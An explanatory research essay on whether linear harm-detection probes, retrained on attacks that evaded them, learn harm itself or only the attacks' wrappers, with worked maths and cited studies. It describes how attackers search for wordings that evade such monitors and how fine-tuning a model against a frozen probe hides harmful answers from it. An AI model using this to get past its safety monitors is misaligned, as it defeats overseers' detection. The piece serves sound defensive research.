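# Do harm-detection probes retrained on attacks generalise beyond those attacks?

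## How a probe is trained, attacked and retrained

A harm-detection probe is a small linear classifier that reads a language model's internal activations and scores each request or answer for harmfulness. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what neural networks represent. Companies now also use them to spot users who want help with harmful tasks, such as carrying out a cyberattack or making a chemical weapon. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the probes that monitor public versions of Google's Gemini models.

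Attackers look for wordings that such a monitor misses. When a developer learns of some, the easiest response is to add them to the training data and refit the probe, repeating this as new ones turn up. The refitted probe will usually catch the attacks added to its training data. Its ability to catch others depends on whether it learned something about harm or only the strings and styles of those texts.

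### From a text to a score

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the token's activation at that layer. In a large model, this vector is a list of several thousand numbers. It depends on the token and everything before it, so "shoot" can have quite different activations in a question about photography and in a threat.

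Training a probe leaves the model unchanged, and the probe usually reads activations from a single layer. Kramár and colleagues use a middle layer. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues train probes to detect any conversation with serious consequences, rather than harm specifically. They chose layer 31 of 80 by training on part of their data and scoring on the rest. In *NeuroBreak* (2025), harm probes' accuracy rose from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in later ones.

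Call the activation h. The probe consists of a vector of weights w, one for each number in h, and a single extra number b. Its output is

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The weights w and the offset b are the only values a probe learns. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results, and adding b gives the total z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 gives 0.5, 2 gives 0.88, and −2 gives 0.12. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the score rises as an activation lies further along it.

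The probe scores each token, so the developer also needs a pooling rule to combine those scores into one for the whole text. The simplest rule averages the token scores. Others take the highest score, the score of the last token, or the highest average over a short sliding window. A softmax rule takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more, and an attention rule learns a second vector that sets the weights. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from attention, softmax and the plain average, and consistently poor ones from the last token.

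On long texts, the pooling rule can greatly change a probe's error rates. The mean-pooled linear probe of Kramár and colleagues missed 99% of the cyberattack requests buried in very long prompts, where the many harmless tokens outweigh the few harmful ones in the average. A linear probe scored by the peak of a running average missed under 2% of them, but it falsely flagged 14% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe.

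To train the probe, a developer collects texts with labels, y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless, and lets an optimiser find the w and b that minimise

average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

where p is the probe's score. The first part is the logistic loss. A harmful text with a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum behind that average, and one with a score of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the attacks that the old probe missed most badly pull hardest on the new weights. The second part is a penalty on the squared length of w, and the number λ sets its strength.

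Training includes the penalty because a probe has so many weights. In d dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of up to d + 1 points, unless the points are specially aligned. With several thousand weights and only a few hundred texts, a probe could fit random labels, so a perfect score on the training attacks is no evidence that it has learned anything about harm. The penalty discourages reliance on the quirks of a single text and favours directions that many examples share, but the shared feature could be formatting rather than harm.

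### Why developers use probes

The usual alternative is a guard model, a separate language model fine-tuned or prompted to classify the text of the conversation. A guard model has to process every token itself, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model computes anyway to produce its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe that reads every layer of a large model, and about 8 billion for a small guard model. Its deployed system puts a probe in front of a guard model. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes comparable to medium-sized guard models with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Activation Monitoring* reports that probes and guard models also fail on different inputs, which is a reason to run both.

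Fine-tuning a guard model can change the features it computes from a text, but refitting a probe changes only w and b. The refitted probe can give new weight to what the monitored model already represents, but cannot add to it. If a disguise keeps the monitored model from representing that a request is dangerous, no choice of w will let the probe detect the danger. The refitted probe may still succeed on the training attacks by detecting the disguise instead.

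### Detection, false alarms and AUROC

To turn scores into decisions, the developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags every input that scores above it. The detection rate is the share of harmful inputs that the probe flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Suppose a probe gives four harmful texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five harmless texts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 gives a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm but misses a second harmful text, so the detection rate falls to 50% and the false-alarm rate to 0%.

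AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The nine texts make 20 pairs of one harmful and one harmless text. The harmful text scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it does not depend on a threshold.

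AUROC can hide a failure because it depends only on how the scores rank the texts. If all nine scores were halved, the AUROC would still be 0.85, but no text would reach 0.5, so detection at that threshold would fall to zero. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a milder case. Its probes are meant to detect prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider plants in an email or web page for an AI agent to read. In applications absent from the training data, the probes with improved training data ranked plainly worded injections better than standard probes did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78). At a threshold of 0.5, however, they flagged 58% of those injections, while the standard probes flagged 95%.

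### One round of the loop

Security researchers called this procedure iterative adversarial retraining before anyone applied it to probes. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022) uses the term for other kinds of detector. Checkervarty (2026) ran ten rounds of the procedure on linear probes in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, with harmful replies as one of three targets.

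A round begins with a person or program searching for inputs that the current probe gets wrong. Checkervarty described the probe's target to a language model and had it write about 150 conversations per round for each type of error.

Researchers then have to confirm the labels, because a text that the probe scores as harmless may actually be harmless. Disguising a request can remove what made it dangerous. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful requests as stories, then checked that the answers to the rewritten versions were still harmful. Checkervarty had a second language model judge every candidate and kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 7 out of 10. A filter then dropped the fifth of the texts whose labels were easiest to predict from word counts alone. Each round left between 10 and 60 usable examples. Even careful labelling leaves errors. When a language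 model audited one of Checkervarty's four harm test sets, it rejected about a sixth of the labels, mostly because they reflected the user's request rather than the reply.

The developer adds the confirmed attacks to the training data, refits the probe and chooses a new threshold, because refitting changes the scores of all inputs, old and new. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold on a separate validation set and count a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Even a carefully chosen threshold may not suit other data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset did not work on another.

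The round ends with a test on held-out inputs, which the developer has not used for training or for any choice made during training. If the developer uses a set of attacks to choose the layer, the threshold or the stopping round, that set is no longer held out.

### Choices that change the outcome

Developers who retrain on the same attacks can end up with different probes, depending partly on whether they refit from scratch, as Checkervarty did in every round, or continue from the old weights. For a mean-pooled probe with the penalty above, the loss has a single lowest point, so a fit that runs to completion on the same data ends in the same place wherever it starts. The starting weights matter if training stops early, if the pooling rule gives the loss several low points, or if the developer trains without the old data. In that last case, the old data influences the result only through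 the starting weights. McKenzie and colleagues trained a finished probe for 20 more epochs (passes through the data) on new samples alone, and found that as few as 32 samples helped.

Dropping old data lets w shift towards the newest attacks, so the probe may stop detecting earlier ones. Keeping everything, as Checkervarty did, risks giving the new attacks too little influence. If 50 new attacks are added to 5,000 old examples, they make up about 1% of the terms in the average loss, so the probe can misclassify several of them with little effect on that average. Counting each new attack ten times raises their share to about 9%, but also increases the influence of any mislabelled text among them.

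The choice of harmless examples to add alongside the attacks may matter more than any of this. Suppose every new attack uses role play as its wrapper, the text an attacker puts around a harmful request to disguise it, and the training data contains no harmless role play. Role play then becomes a surface cue, a feature that goes with the harmful label in the training data without making a text harmful. A probe that flags all role play would fit the data perfectly. The remedy is to add clean twins, harmless texts that match an attack in everything except the harmful content. Checkervarty gave every new example a minimally edited twin with the opposite label. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain how a past breach happened.

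Kale and Vishwanath measured the effect for prompt injections on six open models. They used two kinds of harmless example: clean twins, which are the same moment of the same conversation without the injection, and look-alikes, which are harmless notices in the injection's formatting. With the classifier held fixed, adding both kinds and some plainly worded attacks to the training data cut false alarms from 59% to 17% on clean twins and from 95% to 11% on look-alikes. Probes still flagged 89% of the look-alikes when only twins were added, and 37% of the twins when only look-alikes were added. Each kind mostly stopped the probes from relying on the cue it shared with the attacks (the conversation for twins, the formatting for look-alikes) and did much less about the other cue. Harm probes have a similar weakness. Those in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite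 Rotation* flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound harmful.

### Six grades of newness

"The probe catches new attacks" can mean at least six things. In the examples below, the training data includes a request for help with a burglary, written as a scene from a play.

| Test input | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same string | Nothing | The same scene, word for word |
| Reworded attack | The wording; the request and the method stay | The burglary scene with fresh dialogue |
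| New request in a known wrapper | The harmful request | A scene from a play about forging a prescription |
| New family | The method of attack | The burglary request posed as an exam question |
| New dataset | The source of the texts, harmful and harmless alike | Requests that another team collected for its own purposes |
| Fresh attacker | Whatever someone finds who starts searching only after the last refit | Unknown until the search is over |

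A probe can pass several of these tests for the wrong reason. It could catch the forged prescription because it flags plays, and the exam question because it flags burglary. An attack family is a set of attacks that share a method or a wrapper. Testing a probe on a new family means keeping that whole family out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) does this with a fine-tuned text classifier rather than a probe, setting aside one type of attack at a time and training on the rest.

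The grades are not strictly ordered by difficulty, because a new dataset may consist of blunt requests that are easier to catch than a well-made reworded attack. Checkervarty's loop was scored on held-out datasets, where the harm probes' mean AUROC rose slightly from 0.876 to 0.888 after ten rounds in the better of two settings. These scores do not measure how well the probes would have done on reworded versions of the attacks they trained on, or on attacks from a new attacker.

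A fresh attacker differs from the other five because its search responds to the current probe. A test set's name doesn't reliably show which kind of test it is. Kramár and colleagues call one set "adaptive red teaming", but it is a test on a new family, because a language model rewrites each request once with no feedback from the probe.

There are two main views on whether retraining a probe on attacks helps it catch other attacks. On the first, refitting turns w towards a direction that all kinds of harmful text share in the model's activations, so the probe also catches attacks unlike any in its training data. On the second, refitting turns w towards whatever distinguishes the newly added attacks, including their wrappers and stock phrases, so the probe improves on those attacks and their near copies but misses the next family of attacks about as often as before.

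## The case that retraining teaches the probe what harm is

On the optimistic view, a language model learns to recognise harmful requests during its own training, so its activations already carry that information and the probe only has to find the direction that represents it. The first training set leaves that direction poorly determined, because many other features of the texts correlate with the harmful label. Each attack the probe misses shows that one of those features is not a reliable sign of harm. After retraining on enough varied attacks, the only directions that still fit the data should be ones that reflect what all the harmful texts share.

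### Why a missed attack should help

The standard datasets contain obvious cues that a probe could learn instead of harm. Every prompt in AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, ends with a full stop, while the harmless instructions in the Alpaca dataset almost never do. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found that a classifier given only the final punctuation told the two sets apart with an AUROC above 0.99. He stripped the punctuation before training any probes.

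A toy example shows how an attack helps. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for a harmful text and −1 for a harmless one, and the second is 3 if the text ends with a full stop and −3 if it does not. If every harmful training text ends with a full stop and no harmless one does, the harmful texts are all at (1, 3) and the harmless ones at (−1, −3). With the offset b fixed at 0, any weights w₁ and w₂ with w₁ + 3w₂ > 0 classify every training text correctly, including (0, 1), which uses only the punctuation. Penalising the length of w makes the fitted weights point in the direction (1, 3), so the probe gives the full stop three times as much weight as the harm.

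Now an attacker leaves off the full stop. The attack sits at (1, −3), and with weights of (1, 3) its total is 1 − 9 = −8, so the probe misses it. Including the attack in the training data adds a second condition, w₁ − 3w₂ > 0. A probe that meets both conditions has to give harm more than three times the weight it gives the full stop.

A real activation has thousands of numbers, but the logic is the same. Each labelled text adds one condition on w and b. Most new texts change little, because the current probe already satisfies their conditions. A missed attack adds a condition that the current probe violates, so retraining must change w or b to satisfy it. By this argument, 50 missed attacks should teach a probe more than 50 harmful texts that it already catches.

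The strongest form of the argument rests on a theorem about the perceptron, an early linear classifier that adjusts its weights after each mistake. Suppose some boundary separates all harmful texts from all harmless ones, every text lies at least a distance γ from it, and no activation is longer than R (counting b as one more weight). The perceptron then makes at most (R/γ)² mistakes, regardless of how many numbers each activation contains or the order in which the examples arrive. If R is ten times γ, even an attacker who picks every example can cause at most 100 mistakes.

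The exact bound does not apply to refitting a logistic probe, which is a different procedure. But the theorem shows the argument's main assumption, which is that one direction separates every harmful text an attacker could write from every harmless text, with a wide gap between them. If a probe's AUROC on a test set is below 1, its direction does not fully separate even the texts in that set.

### Whether the model has such a direction

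Llorente-Saguer looked for a harm direction in 12 small models from four families, most with about a billion parameters or fewer. He fitted each direction to 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca, then tested it partly on held-out datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.982. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the probes caught about 80% of the harmful ones. On harmful prompts from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, the AUROC against Alpaca was about 0.96. It rose slightly when he replaced Alpaca with harmless prompts written to sound harmful.

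A third of the models were "abliterated", meaning their weights had been edited to remove the direction that drives refusals. The harm probes' AUROCs on these models were within 0.003 of those on the versions that still refuse. The harm signal that the probes detect therefore seems to be separate from refusal. This matters for the optimistic view because an attack can succeed by suppressing refusal while leaving that signal intact.

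All of this evidence comes from plainly worded English requests. Llorente-Saguer did not test disguised requests and named adversarial input as the most likely place for the linear account to fail.

A probe retrained on one kind of harm would gain little on others unless the different kinds shared a direction. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each type of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They then used singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for the largest share of the 55 weight vectors' total squared length. In every layer but one, that share was at least 95%. If the vectors are equally long, a typical probe in those layers lies within about 13° of the shared direction.

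The experiment's design may explain some of this agreement. Each probe used ten harmful prompts of its own type and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, apparently the same ten each time. All 55 probes could therefore share a component that separates Alpaca's style from that of the harmful questions, even if the types of harm had nothing in common. The words the probes scored highest included "say", "top" and "stopped". When Shah and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on HarmBench requests and school maths problems, accuracy averaged 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

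Their steering experiment is better evidence that the shared direction has to do with harm. When they subtracted that direction from Llama's activations while the model was answering, the success rate of an automated attack fell from 94% to 50%. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the attack succeeded every time with or without the subtraction.

Both papers also tested whether the direction is the only one that works, by deleting it from the activations and fitting a new probe to what remained. Shah and colleagues' new probes were still right about 87% of the time, compared with 90% for the originals. In Llorente-Saguer's main setting, the AUROC fell to an average of 0.60 across four models, and to near chance on two of them. His test is stricter because he used more prompts and drew many of the test prompts from other sources. Shah and colleagues had only 20 prompts per probe and held out a tenth of that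 data, or about two prompts.

Retraining can work even if there are several harm directions. Having more than one could even help, because an attack that hides the harm along one direction might leave it visible along another, and the next refit could shift the probe's weight to that direction.

The direction a probe finds also depends on how it reads the activations. Llorente-Saguer compared two ways of pooling a prompt's activations into a single vector. One takes the largest value in each dimension across the prompt's tokens, and the other takes the activation of the last token after the instruction. The resulting harm directions were about 73° apart, although each still detected harm well on vectors pooled the other way. He concluded that probing finds a direction suited to one way of reading the activations, which need not be the feature the model itself uses. This is not a problem for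 a developer who keeps the same layer and pooling rule from round to round, because the argument needs a shared direction only within one set-up.

### Content behind unfamiliar wording

A probe that has learned only words and phrases should fail when those change. XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, checks for this reliance on wording by using the same alarming words in harmless and harmful prompts, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that probes tested on a group of prompts excluded from their training beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. On prompts from other sources, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, so how much the probes detect beyond wording depends on the test set.

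Ciphers change the wording more drastically. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, trained a linear probe on ordinary text and then applied it to text encoded in five character-level ciphers. The AUROC was about 60%, close to chance, because the model could not read the ciphers. He and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on the ciphers and attached the same probe without retraining it. The AUROC rose to as much as 98.85%, compared with 99.90% on plain text. (The paper's abstract gives 98.85% as a minimum, but the results section gives it as a maximum.)

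This result is hard to explain if the probe had memorised strings, since the encoded prompts look nothing like its training texts. Once the model could decode a prompt, harmful content apparently moved the activations in much the same direction as before. The low score before fine-tuning also fits the optimistic view, which holds that a probe can find only what the model has understood.

A cipher changes the characters of a text but keeps its phrasing and wrapper. If the probe had learned to flag stock phrases or role play, it would still flag the decoded text. The result is therefore much stronger evidence against the probe having memorised strings than against it relying on style. It also comes from a model that He and colleagues had changed, and an attacker facing a deployed probe usually can't change the model.

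Another finding, from He and colleagues, complicates the optimistic argument. Earlier probes kept raising false alarms on harmless biology questions, even though their training data included plenty of harmless biology. He and colleagues put part of the blame on pooling rules that let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. When they required several stretches of text to support a verdict, the detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate improved by about 36% over strong earlier probes. If they are right, probes will keep relying on some misleading cues however many examples a developer adds, because the pooling rule favours those cues.

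The closest test on attacks written by people is in a paper from the AI company Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It describes probes trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. The training data included prompts in many languages, ciphers and jailbreak templates (ready-made wrappers for harmful requests). The harmful test prompts were about 4,000 dangerous biology questions, altered with transformations, some seen in training and some held out, and another 2,500 inputs that red-teamers (people hired or invited to attack a system) had used to get harmful answers from a model while testing other classifiers.

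The team compared the probes with fine-tuned language models of several sizes, only at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%. The two best probes did better than a fine-tuned model that used 2% of the monitored model's computation, but worse than one that used 9%. One scored each token and took the highest moving average of those scores. The other read the last token of a question, added to the prompt, about whether the prompt was harmful. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest fine-tuned model.

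Probes trained on varied synthetic attacks did fairly well on attacks from people who had never seen those training data. But the red-teamers did not know about the probes, so they could not adapt to them. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that probes might hold up relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they sit inside the model the attacker is trying to manipulate. The study also did not compare these probes with ones trained on fewer kinds of attack, so it does not show how much the variety helped.

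### When the model changes instead of the attacks

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a much harder test of harm probes, in which researchers trained the monitored model itself to lower the probes' scores. They used Mistral 7B Instruct and an abliterated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct. They trained the first probes on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. In each of 50 steps, the model wrote answers, the probe scored them, and the researchers adjusted the model's weights to lower the scores. A penalty kept the model's answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model.

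When the researchers left the probe frozen, its scores soon fell into the harmless range while the model's answers stayed harmful. The activations for harmful and harmless answers were still easy to separate, but both groups had shifted together across the probe's fixed boundary.

When researchers refitted the probe after every fine-tuning step, the model's answers became much less harmful, and the probe's direction rotated by up to about 90° from its starting direction. Probes fitted from scratch to the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before fine-tuning. *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, which covers closely related experiments, reports that a newly fitted probe could separate harmful from harmless answers at every layer.

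The 90° turn is not direct evidence against a shared harm direction in a fixed model, because the model in these experiments was changing. Each update pushed its activations along whatever direction the probe was using at the time. In the retraining loop, the monitored model doesn't change, so a given text has the same activation in the tenth round as in the first. If one direction separates harm from everything else in that model, it stays the same between rounds.

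The 90° turn does count against the stronger idea that harm has one permanent place in a model's activations. Directions at 90° share no component, so the retrained probe measures something the old one did not. Different fitting methods would not normally produce such a large gap, since Llorente-Saguer's two main methods gave directions only about 9° apart on the same activations. The most likely explanation is that fine-tuning weakened the separation along the old direction, and refitting picked out another. If so, harm can show up along several directions, as Shah and colleagues' refitting test suggests.

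The angle between the old and new probe directions is only a rough guide to how much worse the old probe performs, because part of the turn can be towards directions in which texts hardly differ. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports turns of 17° to 35° between a base model and models fine-tuned from it. On XSTest, the old probe's AUROC fell by at most 0.011 and sometimes rose. Llorente-Saguer found a larger drop in performance in Gemma-3, where the direction turned by 73° between the base and instruction-tuned versions. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection rate was 75% for the direction fitted to the tuned model and 17.5% for the one fitted to the base model.

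Attacks also shift activations differently from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning against a frozen probe shifted the activations for harmful and harmless answers together, so moving the threshold could have restored much of the detection. An attacker changes only the harmful texts, so the developer needs a direction along which those texts still differ from ordinary traffic. The fine-tuning experiments do not show that every attack leaves such a direction.

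A fresh probe's success doesn't prove that it detects harm, either. In one of the paper's examples, a fine-tuned model treated a request involving a bomb as a request for a dessert recipe. A fresh probe rated the answer harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The paper presents this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but a probe that had learned only the word would behave the same way.

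### What varied attacks should add

A mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 that an adaptive attack had altered. Someone who believes retraining teaches the probe what harm is would treat those 300 as the most useful training data available, because the current weights misclassify every one. Whether training on them would help with other attacks depends on what the altered prompts still have in common with plain harmful ones. If each attack method works through its own features, as Kirch and colleagues report for jailbreaks, the retrained probe may learn little from one attack that helps it detect another.

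Two experiments have compared training on one kind of attack with training on several, though neither used a harm probe. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) tests a defence that rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. The defence rejected 96.4% of attacks on average when trained only on plain harmful requests, 98.3% when trained only on human-written jailbreaks, and 96.6% when trained on both plus machine-optimised jailbreaks.

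*BASIS* (2026) trained a probe on each of six types of prompt injection attack and tested each probe on all six. Every probe ranked the injected texts perfectly, even on attack types it had not trained on. Training on a mixture of the types made the scores better calibrated, meaning closer to the true probabilities, but could not improve a perfect ranking.

Both results suggest that different attacks share something a defence can learn from just one kind. Neither result shows that training on more kinds improves detection, but training on one kind had already brought detection close to its maximum, so almost no further improvement was possible. A useful test of the optimistic view would start with a family of attacks that the probe often misses.

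If this view is right, retraining should raise detection on attack families that the developer kept out of training, without raising the false-alarm rate. The gain should grow as the training attacks become more varied, even if their total number stays the same, because ten attacks with one wrapper mostly rule out the same false lead. For example, a probe retrained on 300 attacks from six families should catch more of a seventh than a probe retrained on 300 attacks from a single family. Probes retrained on different mixtures of families should also have more similar directions as the mixtures broaden, and later rounds of retraining should turn w less than early ones.

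## The case that retraining teaches the probe its attacks

The pessimistic view combines two separate claims. The first is that a retrained probe memorises the exact texts added to its training data, so it flags those texts but does no better than before on reworded versions. The second is that the probe learns to recognise families of attacks, such as those that use role play or a stock opening. It would then catch reworded attacks and new requests in the same format, but still miss attacks made by another method.

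A probe that had learned families of attacks could give its developer good results for months, until attackers changed their method, whereas the first reworded attack would reveal that a probe had memorised strings.

### Room to memorise

A probe has ample capacity to memorise. Each of p points can be labelled harmful or harmless, so there are 2^p possible labellings. Thomas Cover's 1965 counting theorem gives C(p, N), the number of these labellings that some linear boundary through the origin can reproduce when each point has N coordinates.

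Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the number by adding one point at a time. Take a labelling of the first p points that some boundary reproduces. If such a boundary can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift either way gives that point either label, so one labelling becomes two. Otherwise the new point can have only one label. Forcing the boundary through a given point removes one dimension of freedom, so C(p, N − 1) of the old labellings become two. Hence

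C(p + 1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N − 1)

and working back to a single point gives

C(p, N) = 2 × the sum of (p − 1 choose i) for i = 0 to N − 1

A probe's offset acts as an extra coordinate with the same value for every text, so a probe on d-dimensional activations has N = d + 1. When p is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2^p, which is the source of the d + 1 limit mentioned earlier. In a plane, for example, a straight line can reproduce all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings it cannot reproduce are those that give one pair of opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label.

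Llama-3.1-8B's activations have 4,096 numbers each, so a probe on them can fit any labelling of 4,097 texts. By Cover's formula, it can still fit over 98% of the labellings of 8,000 texts, but only half of those of 8,194 and about 1% of those of 8,400. If a developer adds 50 attacks to 5,000 old examples, the probe could almost certainly fit the combined set even if its labels were random.

The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no set of N or fewer points is linearly dependent. Random points almost always meet this condition, but *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that structured data usually do not. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes that if all the points lie in a smaller subspace, the theorem still holds with the subspace's dimension in place of the full one. If 200 attacks built from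 one template varied in only 50 dimensions, a probe would be guaranteed to fit every labelling of only 51 of them.

Real activations probably lie near such a subspace rather than exactly in it. The probe can still use the small differences outside the subspace to distinguish texts, but this requires large weights, which the penalty on w discourages.

### What the penalty prevents

Suppose that part of a text's activation is unique to that text and has length s. Adding a weight c along that part raises the text's total by c × s, leaves every other text's total unchanged, and adds c² to the squared length of w. The larger s is, the less the squared length of w has to grow to raise the text's total by a given amount.

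The penalties that developers use may be too weak to prevent this. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* uses the default penalty of a popular software library, after rescaling every coordinate to the same spread. For a probe trained on 450 prompts, that default corresponds to a λ of about 0.001 in the loss formula given earlier. On Llama-3.1-8B, a typical rescaled activation has a length of about 64, the square root of 4,096. If a part of length 30 were unique to one text, memorising that text by raising its total from −2 to 2 would add about 0.00002 to the penalty and take over 200 times as much, about 0.004, off the average loss.

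The penalty still pushes the probe towards shared features, but texts from the same attack family share a wrapper as well as harmfulness. How much weight the probe gives each depends on how strongly each appears in the activations and how many families the training data include.

### An illustration with harm, family and string

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose the activation of every attack has three parts:

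activation = a·u + g·f + s·v

The direction u is the same for all harmful texts, f is the same for all attacks in one family, and v is specific to one text. The directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The numbers a, g and s are the strengths of the harm, the family and the string. Harmless inputs are at the origin. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score is w·activation, with no offset or sigmoid, so every harmless input scores 0.

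The developer trains on K families with m attacks in each, and chooses the shortest w that gives every training attack a score of 1. The threshold is 0.5, halfway between the scores of the training attacks and the harmless inputs. The shortest w is a reasonable stand-in for a real probe, as Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) explain in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*. When a linear boundary can separate the training data, logistic regression approaches the boundary with the widest margin as the penalty shrinks towards zero. The shortest w gives that same boundary.

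By symmetry, w has one weight for harm, the same weight for each of the K families, and the same weight for each of the Km strings. Minimising its length gives

- harm weight = a/D
- family weight = g/(KD)
- string weight = s/(KmD)

where D = a² + g²/K + s²/(Km). A reworded attack keeps the harm and the family but has a new string, so it scores (a² + g²/K)/D. An attack from a new family keeps only the harm and scores a²/D. A harmless text in a known wrapper has only the family part, and scores (g²/K)/D.

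With a = 1, g = 3 and s = 5, the scores are as follows.

| Training attacks | Reworded attack | Attack from a new family | Harmless text in a known wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attack | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| 100 attacks from one family | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 10 families of 10 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 50 families of 2 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.13 |

The probe trained on one attack flags only that attack, so it has memorised a string. After training on 100 attacks from one family, it easily flags reworded attacks, but it also flags harmless texts in the same wrapper and misses attacks from other families. If the 100 training attacks come from ten families instead, an attack from a new family scores just below the threshold, and with fifty families it scores well above.

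The probe catches a new family only if a² is greater than g²/K + s²/(Km). With these strengths, no number of attacks is enough if they come from nine or fewer families, and with ten families the developer needs at least 26 attacks from each. The reworded attack's score falls slightly as the probe gets better at catching new families.

Optimists and pessimists can both accept this arithmetic but disagree about the ratio of g to a. If the family part were half as strong as the harm part instead of three times as strong, 100 attacks from one family would give a new family a score of 0.67, and the probe would catch it. Nobody has measured this ratio for the attacks that harm probes miss.

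There is reason to expect it to be unfavourable. The example leaves out the old training data, which would already have given the probe some weight on u. If the old probe still missed an attack, either the harm part of that attack is weak or its wrapper pushes the score down. The mid-layer probe in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* separated plain harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.933, but the adaptive attack lowered harmful prompts' scores by about 66 points. Even the highest-scoring altered prompt got −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2. Attackers search for texts that the probe misses, so the attacks that reach the developer tend to have a small a, a large g, or both. If a is zero, attacks from a new family score zero no matter how many families the developer collects.

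### When old data outweigh the new attacks

Retraining looked more powerful than this in the previous section's full-stop example because each activation had only two numbers, too few for the probe to memorise the attack. A single attack without a full stop forced the probe to give harm more than three times the weight of punctuation.

Suppose each text also has a part of its own, of length 5, and the training data contain thousands of old texts and one attack without a full stop. The shortest w that puts every text on the correct side with a margin of at least 1 now gives harm a weight of 0.21 and the full stop a weight of 0.26. It classifies the attack correctly by also giving weight to that attack's own part. A second attack without a full stop has a total of 0.21 − 3 × 0.26, or about −0.57, so the probe misses it. The probe catches a new attack of this kind only once the training data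 contain six others.

Sagawa and colleagues prove a more general version of this. In their model, each example has a core feature that reflects the true label, a spurious feature that usually agrees with it, and many noise features that a classifier can use to memorise individual examples. They assume that the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature and misleading in at most about one example in 2,000. With enough noise features, the widest-margin classifier then misclassifies at least two-thirds of new examples in the group it handles worst. A classifier that relies on the spurious feature has to memorise only the few exceptions, while one that relies on the noisier core feature has to memorise some fraction of the whole dataset, which takes a longer w.

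One of their experiments is close to probing, although it used photographs rather than text. They trained logistic regression on features from a fixed image network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using photographs in which the background usually matched the type of bird. With 90 features, the classifier got 17.7% of the worst training group wrong and 26.6% of the corresponding test group. With enough features to fit every training example, its error on the worst test group was never below 42.4%.

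Counting each new attack several times during retraining may achieve little. Sagawa and colleagues point out that when a classifier can fit all its data and the regularisation penalty is close to zero, reweighting the examples does not change the final boundary. In models that could fit all their data, a stronger penalty reduced error on the worst-performing group but raised average error.

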